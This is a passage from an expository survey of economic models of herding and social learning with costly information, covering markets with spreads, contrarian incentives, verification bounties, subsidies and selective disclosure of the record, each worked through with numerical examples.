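In the example, these are 0.146 and 0.854. At a fixed price of 0.5, agents offered the same signal at the same cost would buy it only when the public belief is between 0.4 and 0.6.

Nikandrova says the price freezes once the public belief reaches one of these limits, perhaps after overshooting it. In this example, the belief approaches a limit but never reaches it, which is called a limit cascade. Close to 0.854, each purchase of the asset closes about 80 percent of the remaining gap, and the share of value traders who buy signals shrinks with the gap.

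The price can settle near the wrong limit. Since the odds on the false state must on average equal their starting value, this happens 14.6 percent of the time if the prior is even and a signal costs 0.1. If a signal costs 0.01, the probability falls to 1.3 percent. If the price were fixed at 0.5, the group would be wrong 30 percent of the time at either cost, because the second agent would copy the first.

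### Why an even belief may not be the most profitable

With no spread, information is most profitable when the public is most uncertain, because p(1 − p) is highest at p = 1/2. But the spread also tends to be widest there, and it can eliminate nearly all the profit when signals are very accurate and liquidity traders are few.

Suppose that signals are perfect and 49 percent of traders are value traders, all of whom buy signals. At a public belief of 0.5, the ask is 0.98 and the bid is 0.02. Only the 4 percent of liquidity traders with the most extreme valuations are willing to trade, and a value trader earns 0.02 from a signal before paying for it. At a public belief of 0.745, the ask is 1, so a trader who gets good news earns nothing. But about a quarter of the time, the trader learns that the asset is worthless and can sell it at the bid of 0.5. The average earnings from a signal are therefore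 0.13, again before paying for it.

When a signal costs 0.1, about 83 percent of value traders buy one at an even belief, and all of them do at a belief of 0.745. More traders can therefore buy signals for a while as the price moves away from one half. When half of all traders are value traders, Nikandrova's calculation implies that profit is no longer highest at an even belief once signal accuracy exceeds about 0.91. The limits at which buying ends do not change, because there is no spread there.

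### What a planner would do

Grossman and Stiglitz left open whether more informative prices would benefit society. Nikandrova can address this question because liquidity traders in the model have their own valuations, so welfare depends on who ends up with the asset. Each liquidity trader gains 0.5 on average if the price equals the true value, 0.25 if the price is 0.5 with no spread, and 0.375 if the price is 0.854.

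Information also has immediate costs. At an even belief in the main example, signals cost 0.04 per arriving trader, and the spread causes a further loss of 0.005 by keeping out liquidity traders whose valuations lie between 0.41 and 0.59. Most of the cost here comes from the signals, whereas Nikandrova emphasises the loss from the spread.

Nikandrova considers a planner who can control how many value traders buy signals, for example with taxes and subsidies, but cannot see the signals. A planner who cares only about the current trader would forbid buying at every public belief, so by that standard the market always buys too much information. A sufficiently patient planner would have traders keep buying signals at the beliefs where the market stops. The planner's patience can reflect the chance that an announcement will reveal the asset's value. A discount factor of 0.94 is equivalent to a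 6 percent chance of such an announcement after each trader.

In a simulation with that discount factor, the planner either has every value trader buy a signal or forbids all of them from buying. The range in which the planner has them buy is wider than the range in which all value traders buy in the market, but narrower than the range in which some do. Value traders in the market therefore buy too few signals just inside the edges of the planner's range and too many just outside it. Nikandrova finds the all-or-nothing policy numerically for these parameter values and does not prove that it holds in general.

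### Traders with different costs

Nikandrova's value traders all face the same cost. In Ali's trading model, costs again vary from person to person, and noise traders replace the liquidity traders with valuations. The noise traders buy, sell or do nothing with equal probability, whatever the price.

Ali proves that prices converge to the asset's true value if and only if information is affordable, meaning that for any positive budget, some traders can buy an informative experiment within it. When people choose between two options at fixed prices, learning also requires some affordable experiments to be strong enough to make a person go against the crowd. Traders have only three possible orders, but their problem is responsive because the price follows the public belief. A trader slightly more optimistic than the public wants to buy, and one slightly more pessimistic wants to sell.

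A wide spread would prevent this. If the ask is 0.59 and the bid is 0.41, a trader who starts from an even belief and buys a signal of accuracy 0.55 never trades. But Ali's result requires responsiveness only where the public belief might settle. If it settled short of certainty, trades would no longer convey information, so the spread would be zero. Any informative signal would then be worth something, so the traders with the lowest costs would buy one and the public belief would move again.

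The earlier signal of accuracy 0.6, with a cost spread evenly from 0 to 1, left a group choosing between two options wrong 40 percent of the time. When half of the traders in a market can buy this signal, about one in 30 of those traders buys it at a public belief of 0.9, and about one in 250 at 0.99. The price therefore converges to the truth. Traders also buy the signal much more often than agents did when they guessed a probability.

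In both papers, when every trader faces a minimum cost, the spread disappears but the price stays away from the true value, so a narrow spread is not evidence that the price is right. For an asset worth 1 or 0, Ali's upper limit on the value of information is 2p(1 − p), which is also Nikandrova's formula for the value of a perfect signal when there is no spread.

Their conclusions differ because they make different assumptions about whether some traders have costs arbitrarily close to zero. If the costs in Nikandrova's example were distributed evenly from 0 to 0.2, the average would still be 0.1, but the price would converge to the truth. The papers also treat uninformed traders differently, which affects the spread and makes Nikandrova's welfare analysis possible but does not determine whether learning is complete.

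Nikandrova says the results are similar if traders can choose the accuracy of their signals. That seems to require a cost that stays significant for weak signals. Suppose accuracy q costs 2.5(q − 0.5)², as in the earlier example where only the first agent bought a signal. With no spread, the signal earns 4(q − 0.5)p(1 − p), which exceeds its cost when q is close enough to one half. Someone would therefore want to buy a signal at every public belief short of certainty, even though all traders have the same cost function. The price then could not settle on the wrong value.

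### Traders who already know something

Costly signals have a different role when traders start with private information. *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* (Galanis and Mikhalishchev, 2024) studies a prediction market that pays each trader for how much she improves on the previous prediction. Together the traders already know enough to work out what a security will pay, but its price may not reveal this.

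For example, suppose one trader knows whether X is true and another knows whether Y is true. The security pays 4 if neither is true, 1 if only Y is, 0 if only X is, and 3 if both are. If these cases have probabilities 1/6, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3, in that order, each trader expects a payment of 2 whatever she knows. Neither trader has a reason to move the price from 2, although together they know the payment.

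If signals are cheap enough, one trader buys one, and the other can learn from her next prediction. Galanis and Mikhalishchev prove that when a security pays a different amount in every state, a low enough positive cost guarantees that the price converges to the security's true value, whoever trades and whatever they know at first. This guarantee takes effect suddenly as the cost falls past a threshold, whereas the average of the traders' separate opinions becomes more accurate gradually. For some securities that pay the same amount in two or more states, convergence is never guaranteed, however low the cost is.

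## Agents who prefer the less popular action

A trader who follows the crowd gets a worse price. Outside markets, people may have other reasons to avoid the popular choice. A popular restaurant has a queue, a crowded research field leaves less credit for a newcomer, and some people simply like to be different. Lukyanov and Ivanik (2025), in *Contrarian Motives in Social Learning*, add such a motive to the model with two actions and normally distributed signals. In September 2026 they revised the paper as *Contrarian Incentives and Costly Social Learning*, which examines in much more detail what information these agents buy and what they learn.

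An agent earns 1 if her action is right, plus k times the share of earlier agents who chose the other action. If k is 0.5 and 90 percent of earlier agents adopted, she earns an extra 0.45 by rejecting and 0.05 by adopting. As before, she sees all past actions, buys a signal of any precision and then acts. The bonus depends only on actions she has already seen, so she doesn't have to guess what later agents will do.

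### The popularity cutoff

Write p for the share of earlier agents who adopted (the first agent treats it as one half). An agent whose belief that adopting is right is b expects b + k(1 − p) from adopting and 1 − b + kp from rejecting. Adopting is at least as good if

b ≥ 1/2 + k(p − 1/2).

The right-hand side is her *cutoff*, c. If k is zero, the cutoff is one half and she takes the action more likely to be right. If k is 0.5 and p is 0.9, the cutoff is 0.7, so an agent who is 65 percent sure that adopting is right still rejects.

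The better of the two actions gives her (1 + k)/2 plus the distance between b and c. She therefore gains from a signal if it takes her belief further from the cutoff on average. If m is the public belief and Q is her belief after the signal, the value of the signal is

E|Q − c| − |m − c|,

where E stands for the average over possible results.

### Where information is worth most

A signal is most valuable when the agent's cutoff equals the public belief. If the cutoff is below the public belief, she adopts without a signal, so a signal helps her only when it lowers her belief below the cutoff. Raising the cutoff makes such results more common and more valuable. If the cutoff is above the public belief, she rejects without a signal, so a signal helps her only when it raises her belief above the cutoff. Raising the cutoff further makes those results rarer.

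Suppose the public belief is 0.8 and 90 percent of earlier agents adopted. The cutoff is then 0.5 + 0.4k, which equals the public belief when k is 0.75. The table shows what a signal of precision 1 is worth to agents with different values of k:

| k | Cutoff | Action without a signal | Value of the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | Adopt | 0.014 |
| 0.25 | 0.6 | Adopt | 0.031 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | Adopt | 0.064 |
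| 0.75 | 0.8 | Either | 0.123 |
| 1 | 0.9 | Reject | 0.026 |
| 1.25 | 1 | Reject | 0 |

When k is 0.75, the signal is worth almost nine times as much as it is to an agent with no taste for the unpopular action. When k is 1.25 or more, no signal has any value, because even an agent who knew that adopting was right would do no better by adopting than by taking the unpopular action for its bonus.

These figures contradict a conclusion of the 2025 version. Lukyanov and Ivanik show there that a higher k never lowers the value of information as long as an agent without a signal would side with the majority. They infer that if she invests at some k, she also invests at every higher k. The first result is right, but its condition fails once k is high enough. In the example, an agent without a signal switches to the minority action at k = 0.75, and the value of information falls as k rises further.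 If the signal costs 0.05, she buys it only when k is between about 0.41 and 0.92. Lukyanov and Ivanik correct this in the revised version, where the value rises until k reaches (m − 1/2)/(p − 1/2) and then falls.

That rise also requires the public belief and the majority to favour the same action. They may not, for example after a late dissenter acts on strong evidence. If the public belief is 0.8 but only 30 percent of earlier agents adopted, the cutoff is 0.5 − 0.2k. Any taste for the unpopular action then moves the cutoff further from the public belief and makes information less valuable.

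When the cutoff and the public belief are equal, a two-valued signal is worth exactly as much to an agent as to a trader who faces a price equal to the public belief. An application in *Congested Observational Learning* (Eyster, Galeotti and colleagues, 2014) explains the resemblance. Buyers choose between two products, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, and the price of each is k times its expected value given the public belief. A buyer's cutoff is then 1/2 + k(m − 1/2), the same formula with the public belief in place of popularity. If k is 1, the price keeps the cutoff equal to the public belief at all times, whereas popularity can do so only with a delay.

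### How popularity catches up

Suppose nobody buys a signal for a while. The public belief stays at m, and each agent adopts if m is at least as high as her cutoff, which means that p is no higher than

1/2 + (m − 1/2)/k.

Popularity moves towards this target. If it is below the target, agents adopt and raise it, and if it is above, they reject and lower it. Each new action changes the overall share by less as the record grows, so popularity settles at the target and the cutoff settles at the public belief. If the target is above 1, popularity cannot reach it, so everyone adopts and the cutoff rises only as far as (1 + k)/2.

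For example, let k be 1 and suppose agents can buy a signal of precision 1 for 0.05. The public belief is 0.9 and 90 of the first 100 agents adopted, so the cutoff is also 0.9. The next agent buys the signal, gets a bad result and rejects. This lowers the public belief to 0.80 but popularity only to 0.89. The cutoff is now so far above the public belief that the signal is worth less than 0.05, so the next three agents reject without buying it. Their rejections lower popularity to about 0.865, so the following agent buys the signal.

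If the record had been ten times as long, with 900 adoptions among 1,000 agents, the pause would have lasted about 36 agents instead of three. Lukyanov and Ivanik prove that, with two-valued signals, pauses can lengthen in proportion to the length of the record. Learning therefore comes in bursts, separated by longer and longer stretches in which actions reveal nothing.

### When the group learns the truth

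The main theorem of the revised paper gives a condition for complete learning. At every public belief short of certainty, some attainable level of popularity must make a signal worth more than it costs. If no level does so at some belief, a group that reaches that belief stops learning.

To see why the condition is enough, suppose the public belief settled at 0.9. Popularity would then settle at the level that brings the cutoff as close as possible to 0.9. By assumption, some signal is worth buying at that level, so agents would keep buying signals with a net value above some fixed amount. Each purchase would move the public belief by at least that amount on average, so the belief could not have settled.

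With normally distributed signals and a cost proportional to a power of precision, the theorem reduces to two requirements. The first is that k is at least 1. As popularity varies, the cutoff ranges from (1 − k)/2 to (1 + k)/2, which covers every public belief from 0 to 1 only if k meets this requirement.

With the earlier cost of 0.005r² for precision r, agents with no taste for the unpopular action stop buying precision at a public belief of about 0.86. If k is 0.5, the cutoff can't exceed 0.75, and agents stop by the time the public belief reaches about 0.935. If k is 1, they never stop for good. For example, at a public belief of 0.99, an agent whose cutoff is also 0.99 buys about 0.52 units of precision, for a net gain of 0.004.

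The second requirement is that, as precision shrinks, its cost falls to zero faster than its square root. An agent whose cutoff equals the public belief m is indifferent between the actions, so a weak signal is worth an amount proportional to the square root of its precision r, as it was at an even belief. For small r, the value is about 0.8m(1 − m)√r. A fixed price per unit of precision meets the requirement, because a small enough purchase costs very little compared with its value. At a price of 0.01 per unit and a k of 1, an agent with a matching cutoff buys about 0.15 units at a public belief of 0.99 and 0.0016 units at 0.999. Purchases keep shrinking as the public belief approaches 1, but they never jump to zero.

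If precision r instead costs 0.1√r, the cost and the value of a weak signal shrink at the same rate. Agents then stop buying signals once the public belief rises above about 0.853 or falls below 0.147, however strongly they prefer the less popular action.

In Burguet and Vives's model, by contrast, a fixed price per unit of precision was enough to stop learning, because the value of a weak signal was only proportional to its precision.

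If k is below 1, the public belief always settles short of certainty. Lukyanov and Ivanik show that the positive minimum on purchased precision applies here too, provided the cost still vanishes faster than the square root of precision. Agents buy no signal when the public belief is near certainty. At less extreme beliefs, they don't buy very weak signals. If the cutoff matches the public belief, a stronger signal is better, and if it doesn't, a weak signal would almost never change their action.

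When k is 0.5 and the cost is 0.005r², the smallest purchase is about 1.25 units, which costs 0.0078. This minimum cost limits the number of purchases. If the prior is even, the expected number of purchases is at most about 4,100, though the true figure is surely far lower.

Eyster and colleagues find the same threshold of 1 with free signals of bounded strength, so the threshold does not come from the cost of information. In their model, an agent's payoff from an action falls by k times the share of earlier agents who chose it, which differs from the bonus only by a constant. Learning is complete if and only if k is at least 1. When signals are costly, the threshold stays the same, but complete learning also depends on the requirement about weak signals.

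### A mild taste can start a herd sooner

*Herding driven by the desire to differ* (Heinsalu, 2019) shows that, again with free signals, a weaker taste for the unpopular action can speed up herding rather than delay it. If people prefer to differ, someone who copies her predecessor anyway must have had a better reason to, so her action is stronger evidence.

Suppose one signal in five has an accuracy of 0.8, the rest have an accuracy of 0.7, and the prior is even. The first agent adopts, which raises the public belief to 0.72. If k is zero, the second agent adopts even after a weak bad result, since her belief is still 0.52. Later agents therefore learn little about her signal from her adoption, and the public belief rises only to about 0.75. A third agent with a strong bad result would still reject.

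If k is 0.1, the second agent's cutoff is 0.55, so a weak bad result now makes her reject. If she adopts, everyone knows she had a good result, and the public belief rises to 0.87. Even a strong bad result then leaves the third agent with a belief of 0.62, above her cutoff of 0.55. She adopts regardless of her signal, and so does everyone after her. The chance that the first two agents agree, and so start a cascade at once, is about 60 percent.

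Heinsalu shows by the same reasoning that a desire to conform can reduce herding, because copying then reveals less. Neither result conflicts with those of Eyster and colleagues, who study what the group eventually learns, while Heinsalu studies how likely each agent is to match the agents before her.

### When popularity moves too fast

The argument for complete learning relies on popularity moving in ever smaller steps. The share of all past actions does move this way, but people may care more about what is popular now. If recent actions count for too much, the cutoff can keep jumping from one side of the public belief to the other without getting close to it.

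Lukyanov and Ivanik give an example in which each action moves popularity 80 percent of the way to 1 or to 0. Precision costs 1 per unit, k is 1 and the prior is even. The first agent buys a very weak signal, with a precision of about 0.01. If she adopts, the public belief rises from 0.5 to 0.52, while popularity rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

The second agent's cutoff is therefore 0.9. No signal is worth buying for her, so she rejects to get the bonus. Popularity falls to 0.18, so the third agent adopts for the same reason, and popularity jumps to about 0.84. Agents keep alternating between rejecting and adopting forever, and popularity swings between values close to 1/6 and 5/6. The public belief stays at 0.52, and half of all actions are wrong. If popularity were instead the share of all past actions, the same agents would learn the truth.

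Eyster and colleagues find a similar pattern when congestion depends on the number of people who chose an action rather than their share, as when a diner cares about the length of a queue. Each action then moves the next agent's cutoff by k/2, however long the record is. As the public belief approaches certainty, a signal of bounded strength can move an agent's belief less and less. Eventually, a single action can move the cutoff across the whole range of beliefs that a signal could produce. From then on, agents switch between the actions without revealing anything about their signals.

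How much the group learns first depends on the size of the jump. With signals of accuracy 2/3 and no congestion, the public belief cannot rise above 0.8. If k is 0.1, it ends above 0.96 or below 0.04, and if k is 0.01, it ends above 0.996 or below 0.004. A diner with a k of 0.01 would choose a restaurant known to be worse only if its queue were a hundred people shorter, yet this slight dislike of queues has a large effect on what the group eventually knows. Eyster and colleagues say that smaller values of k probably also slow learning, because a long enough queue takes more time to form.

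### What an entry fee changes

Any fixed fee for buying a signal rules out complete learning, even if k is large. A signal is worth at most 2m(1 − m), where m is the public belief, and a perfect signal reaches that value when the agent's cutoff equals m. With a fee of 0.05, agents therefore stop buying signals by the time the public belief passes about 0.974. Agents with no taste for the unpopular action would stop by 0.95.

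The earlier limit on the expected number of purchases under a fixed fee holds for every value of k. With a fee of 0.05 and an even prior, the limit is 100 purchases.

Lukyanov and Ivanik work out the exact numbers for a two-valued signal of accuracy 2/3 that costs 0.05. Whenever an agent buys it, her action reveals the result, so each purchase moves the public odds up or down by a factor of two. If k is zero, only the first agent buys. As k rises, agents keep buying at more confident beliefs, but the group's accuracy improves in steps, because the public belief can take only certain values:

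| k | Chance that the public belief ends on the wrong side | Expected purchases | Long-run share of correct actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.11 | 33% | 1 | 67% |
| 0.11 to 0.46 | 20% | 3.6 | 80% |
| 0.46 to 0.73 | 11% | 7 | 89% |
| 0.74 to 0.88 | 6% | 10.6 | 94% |
| 1 | 6% | 10.6 | 89% |
| 2 | 6% | 10.6 | 69% |

A lower price helps only if k is high enough. With a k of 1, cutting the price from 0.05 to 0.005 raises the expected number of purchases to about 24, and the public belief ends up wrong once in 257 times instead of once in 17. With a k of 0.5, the same cut changes nothing, and the group is still wrong one time in nine at any positive price below 0.05. If the price falls to zero over time, the group learns the truth when k is at least 1 but may not when k is lower.

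### Accurate beliefs and wrong actions

In the last three rows of the table, the public belief is equally reliable, but the share of correct actions falls from 94 to 69 percent. Once agents stop buying signals, the public belief is 16/17, or about 0.94, in favour of one action. If k is 0.88 or less, every later agent takes that action. If k is 2, its popularity settles at about 0.72, so about 28 percent of agents choose the other action even though they think it is almost certainly wrong.

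The same thing happens when learning is complete. As the public belief approaches certainty, the share of agents who choose the right action approaches

(1 + k)/(2k).

The share of people who have chosen the right action stops changing at 100 percent if k is 1, 75 percent if k is 2 and 62.5 percent if k is 4. For example, if k is 2 and a quarter of people have chosen the wrong action, the right action earns 1 plus a bonus of 0.5, and the wrong action earns only a bonus of 1.5. The payoffs are equal, so the share stays at 75 percent.

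An observer who judged the group by its actions might conclude that it was poorly informed, because a quarter of its members are always wrong. The mistake would be larger for groups with a stronger taste for the unpopular action, because their choices approach an even split however much they know. In the models without this taste, a lasting split usually means that people disagree or are unsure.

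These agents can take the incorrect action without making a mistake by their own standards. Someone who goes to the second-best restaurant because it has no queue may be happy with her choice. Lukyanov and Ivanik therefore warn against using the share of correct actions to compare welfare across groups with different values of k. For a planner who cares only about correct actions and can pay agents a bonus for taking the less popular action, k = 1 looks ideal in the long run if there is no entry fee, because it is the lowest value that produces complete learning.

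## Paying people to check and limiting what they see

In the models of Burguet and Vives, Ali and Nikandrova, planners dealt with too little private learning by directly controlling purchases of information. A real authority can rarely tell how carefully someone has looked into a question. But it can pay for evidence or for particular actions, and it may be able to decide how much of the record people see.

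### A bounty for proof

In *Verification and the Risk of a Wrong Cascade*, Cheredina and Lukyanov (2025) consider firms that own machines of the same design and decide in turn whether to replace them. The design is either faulty (state H), so that replacing is right, or sound (state L), so that keeping is right. Each firm gets a free private signal and can then pay c for a test, which proves a fault with probability p if there is one and never finds proof if the design is sound. A sponsor pays a bounty V for proof of a fault. Later firms see whether each earlier firm tested, what it found and whether it replaced its machine.

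After seeing its own signal, a firm believes there is a fault with probability x, so its expected bounty from testing is xpV. The test may also improve its decision. If x is below one half, the firm would keep its machine without the test, and the chance of finding proof is worth px. If x is above one half, the firm would replace its machine without the test, and the chance to change its mind if the test finds no proof is worth 1 − (2 − p)x. That value falls to zero at x = 1/(2 − p). Above this point, the firm replaces its machine whatever the result.

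With p = 0.5, a bounty of 2 and a cost of 0.7, the sums are as follows:

| Belief in a fault | Value for the firm's own decision | Expected bounty | Does the firm test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | No |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | Yes |
| 0.65 | 0.025 | 0.65 | No |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | Yes |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | Yes |

Firms therefore test in two separate ranges, from about 0.47 to 0.6 and above 0.7. In the upper range, they test only because they are paid to.

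### What others learn from a failed test

A test that finds no fault multiplies the odds of a fault by 1 − p, which in this example halves them. But the decision to test can also reveal the firm's private signal, so the overall effect depends on what the firm's action would have revealed without the test.

Suppose signals have an accuracy of 0.75 and the prior is even. A first firm whose signal points to a fault believes with probability 0.75 that there is one. Without a test, it replaces its machine, which reveals its signal, and every later firm also replaces its machine. If the test is available, the first firm uses it. If the test fails, the public belief in a fault is only 0.6, and two signals against a fault are then enough to make all later firms keep their machines.

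At a public belief of 0.83, however, every firm would replace its machine whatever its signal, so others learn nothing from the replacement alone. Only firms whose signals point to a fault are willing to test. Seeing a firm start a test therefore raises the public belief to 0.94. If the test fails, the belief drops to 0.88, which still leaves the public more convinced of a fault than before the test.

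Cheredina and Lukyanov calculate how often the firms settle on the wrong action (undecided firms replace, which is why the two errors differ without a test):

| | Faulty machines kept, state H | Sound machines replaced, state L |
|---|---|---|
| No test available | 7.7% | 30.8% |
| Test with a bounty of 2 | 14.2% | 0% |

If the design is sound, firms confident that it is faulty keep testing for the bounty and finding no fault, so a cascade of needless replacement cannot start. If the design is faulty, a test usually proves it eventually, but sometimes early tests miss the fault and persuade everyone to keep a dangerous machine. The average error falls from 19 to 7 percent. With this cost, bounty and test, the two errors move in these directions at every signal accuracy between one half and one.

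On these figures, the bounty therefore does harm overall if keeping a faulty machine is more than about five times as bad as replacing a sound one. That could easily be true if the fault kills people.

### How large a bounty

A larger bounty does not reduce both errors steadily. The next table uses a signal accuracy of 2/3 and a testing cost of 0.2, again with p = 0.5:

| Bounty | Proof found, state H | Faulty machines kept, state H | Sound machines replaced, state L |
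|---|---|---|---|
| No test available | 0% | 14.3% | 42.9% |
| 0 to 0.2 | 33.3% | 22.2% | 11.1% |
| Above 0.2, up to 0.45 | 44.4% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| Above 0.45, up to 1 | 87.5% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Above 1, up to 2.6 | 93.8% | 6.3% | 0% |

When the bounty passes 0.45, firms find proof almost twice as often, but they also keep faulty machines slightly more often. The extra tests come from firms that would otherwise have joined a cascade of replacement. If the design is faulty, replacing the machines is correct, but a run of failed tests can now break the cascade. As long as the test is imperfect, no finite bounty eliminates this error.

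At a bounty of 0.5, the firms run 1.75 tests on average, at a total cost of 0.35, and the sponsor pays out about 0.22. The firms pay for every failed test, and most of the benefit goes to firms later in the line.

It also matters how the reward changes with public belief. Scientists often get more credit for a surprising result than for confirming what everyone believes. Suppose the sponsor pays 1 minus the public belief in a fault, so the reward is also 0.5 at an even prior. Once two firms have replaced their machines, the public belief is 0.8 and proof earns only 0.2. Nobody tests, a cascade starts, and the firms replace sound machines 11 percent of the time instead of never.

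If the test sometimes gives false positives, the bounty can become very expensive. A positive result no longer proves that the design is faulty, so the sponsor may have to pay repeatedly. In the example with a bounty of 2, a single positive result can make firms so confident of a fault that they all test for the money and replace their machines whatever the result. Cheredina and Lukyanov show that if the design is faulty, the chance that testing never stops is more than one in four, however rare false positives are. The sponsor can prevent this by ending the scheme after the first positive result, though that result may be wrong.

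### Paying people to go against the crowd

A sponsor can also reward actions instead of evidence. In *Informational Herding, Optimal Experimentation, and Contrarianism*, Smith, Sørensen and Tian (2021) work out how a planner who cares about later agents would want people to use free signals.

In the opening example, a professor and a student each choose between two kinds of research paper, one right in state H and the other in state L. The strongest signal for H that either can receive doubles the odds of H. A professor who cares only about her own paper ignores her signal when the belief in H is below 1/3, since doubling odds of 1 to 2 only makes them even. A professor who cares only about the student's paper ignores her signal only when the belief is below 1/5. When the belief is between 1/5 and 1/3, a strong signal for H would not justify writing the H paper for its own sake, but writing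 it could raise the student's belief above 1/3, where the student's own signal starts to matter.

The same holds in a long line of agents. A more patient planner lets cascades start at fewer beliefs, but always at some, and the chance of a wrong herd falls to zero as patience increases. For many standard signal distributions, the planner also wants agents to demand stronger evidence for an action the more the public belief favours it. An unpopular action is rarer, so taking it is more informative.

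Selfish agents will not do this on their own. Smith and colleagues show that, when there are two actions, the planner can get the behaviour it wants by paying each agent more if the next one copies her action. The next agent has her own signal, so she is more likely to copy a right action than a wrong one.

That scheme can fail when signals cost money. If the next agent buys no signal, she copies whatever she sees, so the reward doesn't depend on whether the first agent was right. The scheme then gives nobody a reason to learn.

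A simple bonus for the less popular action can still work, but it has to be the right size. In the earlier case, a signal of accuracy 0.7 costs 0.1 and the second agent copies the first. Suppose the first agent has adopted and the designer offers the second a bonus b for rejecting. If she buys a signal and follows it, she rejects 42 percent of the time, so buying beats copying when 0.42b is more than 0.1, or b is more than about 0.24. If b is more than about 0.52, she does better to reject without buying a signal, and her action is then uninformative and wrong 70 percent of the time. If the signal were free, any small bonus would be enough to make her use it, and she would keep using it until the bonus reached 0.69.

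If the designer offers a bonus of 0.25 until two agents in a row agree after a tie, the total payout averages about 0.18. The group ends up right 84.5 percent of the time instead of 70 percent, so the gains of two later agents exceed the total payout.

The designer may need a larger budget than the expected cost suggests. *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning* studies free, unbounded signals, with the goal of keeping the expected number of wrong actions finite. If agents would not reach this goal alone, the designer can reach it with subsidies at an arbitrarily small expected cost, but must be ready to offer substantial subsidies to infinitely many agents. These offers rarely cost anything because they reward an action that few agents take.

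### Hiding part of the record

Limiting what people see can also make them check for themselves. *Crowd Learning without Herding* (Glazer, Kremer and Perry, 2015) studies a planner, such as a crowdfunding platform, that sees every investor's choice but not whether she did any research. Investors know their place in line and learn about earlier choices only from the platform.

For example, suppose a project is equally likely to be good or bad. An investor can pay 0.1 to check it. The check finds a flaw half the time if the project is bad and never if it is good. She earns 1 for the right choice. If she believes the project is good with probability m, where m is above one half, a check is worth 0.5(1 − m) to her, so she checks as long as m is at most 0.8.

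If investors see the full history, three of them check. Each clean result doubles the odds that the project is good, so the belief rises from 0.5 to 0.67, 0.8 and then 0.89, at which point checking stops. A bad project passes all three checks with probability 1/8. A platform with a discount factor of 0.9 would prefer checking to continue until the belief passes 0.98, which takes six clean results.

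If the platform asked each investor to check until one found a flaw, the fourth would infer that the first three had found none, and would back the project without checking. To keep her unsure, the platform must sometimes ask her to check when it already knows that the project is bad. If it does so one time in seven, a request leaves her belief at exactly 0.8, and she checks. For the fifth investor, the proportion has to be one in five. For the sixth, it would be higher still, and the extra check is no longer worth it.

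| | Clean checks before checking stops | Chance that a bad project gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Investors see everything | 3 | 12.5% |
| Best disclosure policy | 5 | 3.1% |
| Platform can order checks | 6 | 1.6% |

The fourth and fifth investors are worse off as a result. Some of them spend money checking a project that the platform knows is bad, and half of those miss the flaw and back it. Their average payoff is 0.875, compared with about 0.94 if they could see everything. Everyone after them gets about 0.98, so the gains of three later investors make up for the losses of these two.

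The platform can do this without private messages by publishing the first two choices, keeping the next three secret until all three have been made, and then publishing the whole record. Banerjee's remedy was to hide the first choices, but here they can stay public because the first investors check anyway. *The Wisdom of the Crowd When Acquiring Information Is Costly*, the 2021 article on the same problem, describes the policy as transparency that varies over time.

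Secrecy has a drawback here because a check can prove only that the project is bad. If the prior is even and signals are equally reliable in both states, a request to check does not make either state seem more likely. The platform can then get as much checking as it wants without requesting pointless checks. In either case, the policy fails if investors can learn about hidden choices another way.

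### Charging people to look at others

A milder way to limit copying is to charge agents to see what others did. In Kultti and Miettinen (2006), *Herding with costly information*, agents get private signals for free but have to pay to see earlier choices. The first two agents use their own signals, and the third pays to see both their choices.

An example with signals of accuracy 0.7 shows why. The first agent's choice is no more reliable than the second agent's own signal, so the second agent gains nothing by looking at it. The third agent can combine three independent signals and be right 78.4 percent of the time. Anyone after her can do just as well by looking only at her choice and copying it, so a herd always starts with the third agent.

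The cost makes the second agent's action more informative, because she no longer copies, but it also means that nobody collects more than three signals. Whether a small cost helps the group depends on what undecided agents do when looking is free. If they toss a coin, the group is right 75.3 percent of the time without the cost, so the cost helps. If they follow their own signals, the group is right 84.5 percent of the time without the cost, so it hurts. Kultti and Miettinen (2007), in *Herding with Costly Observation*, find that when the prior favours adopting, a small cost no longer makes a herd certain. Nei (2019), in *Herding with Costs to Observation*, also finds that such costs can raise or lower the chance of a correct herd.

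The effect can be much larger when signals vary in strength. In Song (2018), *Social Learning with Endogenous Network Formation*, each agent sees her free signal first and then decides whether to pay to see earlier choices. Agents with strong signals don't pay, so their actions keep adding new evidence to the record. Song proves that, if signals are bounded and agents can pay to see the whole history, some positive prices make late agents more accurate than free access does.

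Suppose signals move a 50-50 belief to a value between 0.25 and 0.75, with all values equally likely. If the history is free, the public belief approaches 0.75 or 0.25 and the group is right 75 percent of the time. If the history costs 0.26, someone whose signal alone makes her 74.5 percent sure would not pay even to learn the truth. About 4 percent of late agents are too confident to pay. The others pay for a history that is now almost perfectly reliable, and overall accuracy rises to about 99 percent.

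But these late agents are slightly worse off, with an average payoff of 0.74 after the charge, compared with 0.75 when access was free. The same happens in Song's model at any price high enough to keep people with the strongest signals from paying for the truth. Those who pay then end up with less than the strongest signal alone would give, while free access to the full history eventually gives everyone at least that much. The group therefore gains only if somebody collects the charge and can use it or hand it back. If people spend an evening on an online forum instead of paying money, nobody else receives that time.

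A cost of looking also limits accuracy. If signals are unbounded, every belief between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and looking costs c, then anyone who is more than 1 − c sure will not look. Even if everyone else learns the truth, the group is right only 1 − c² of the time, or 99 percent when c is 0.1. Song shows that late agents reach this accuracy if and only if the number of people they can observe grows without limit.

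If each agent can see only one predecessor, accuracy settles at 1 − c, or 90 percent in the example. An agent who pays to look copies a predecessor who may have followed her own wrong signal or copied someone who was wrong. Song gives 1 − 4c², or 96 percent, by counting everyone who pays as right, but Song's own equilibrium conditions give 1 − c. If looking were free, seeing one predecessor would be enough for accuracy to approach 100 percent.

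### When people look less because others learn less

In Ghosh's model, people with different tastes choose between two options. Each person can pay to see what some members of the previous generation chose, and can then learn about her own taste at an entropy cost with unit price λ. She looks at others' choices first because they may make private learning unnecessary.

When λ is low, a rise in λ makes people learn less about their own tastes and look at others more. The two kinds of learning are *substitutes*, as one would expect. Above some level of λ they become *complements*, and people do less of both as λ rises. This is because λ is the same for everyone, so other people also learn less about their own tastes, and their choices become a poorer guide to how common each taste is. If being right is worth 1, someone who starts out thinking both options are equally likely to suit them chooses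 correctly 98 percent of the time when λ is 0.25, but only 73 percent when λ is 1. If λ keeps rising, all learning eventually stops. For people who start out 70 percent sure that the first option suits them, this happens when λ reaches about 1.18.

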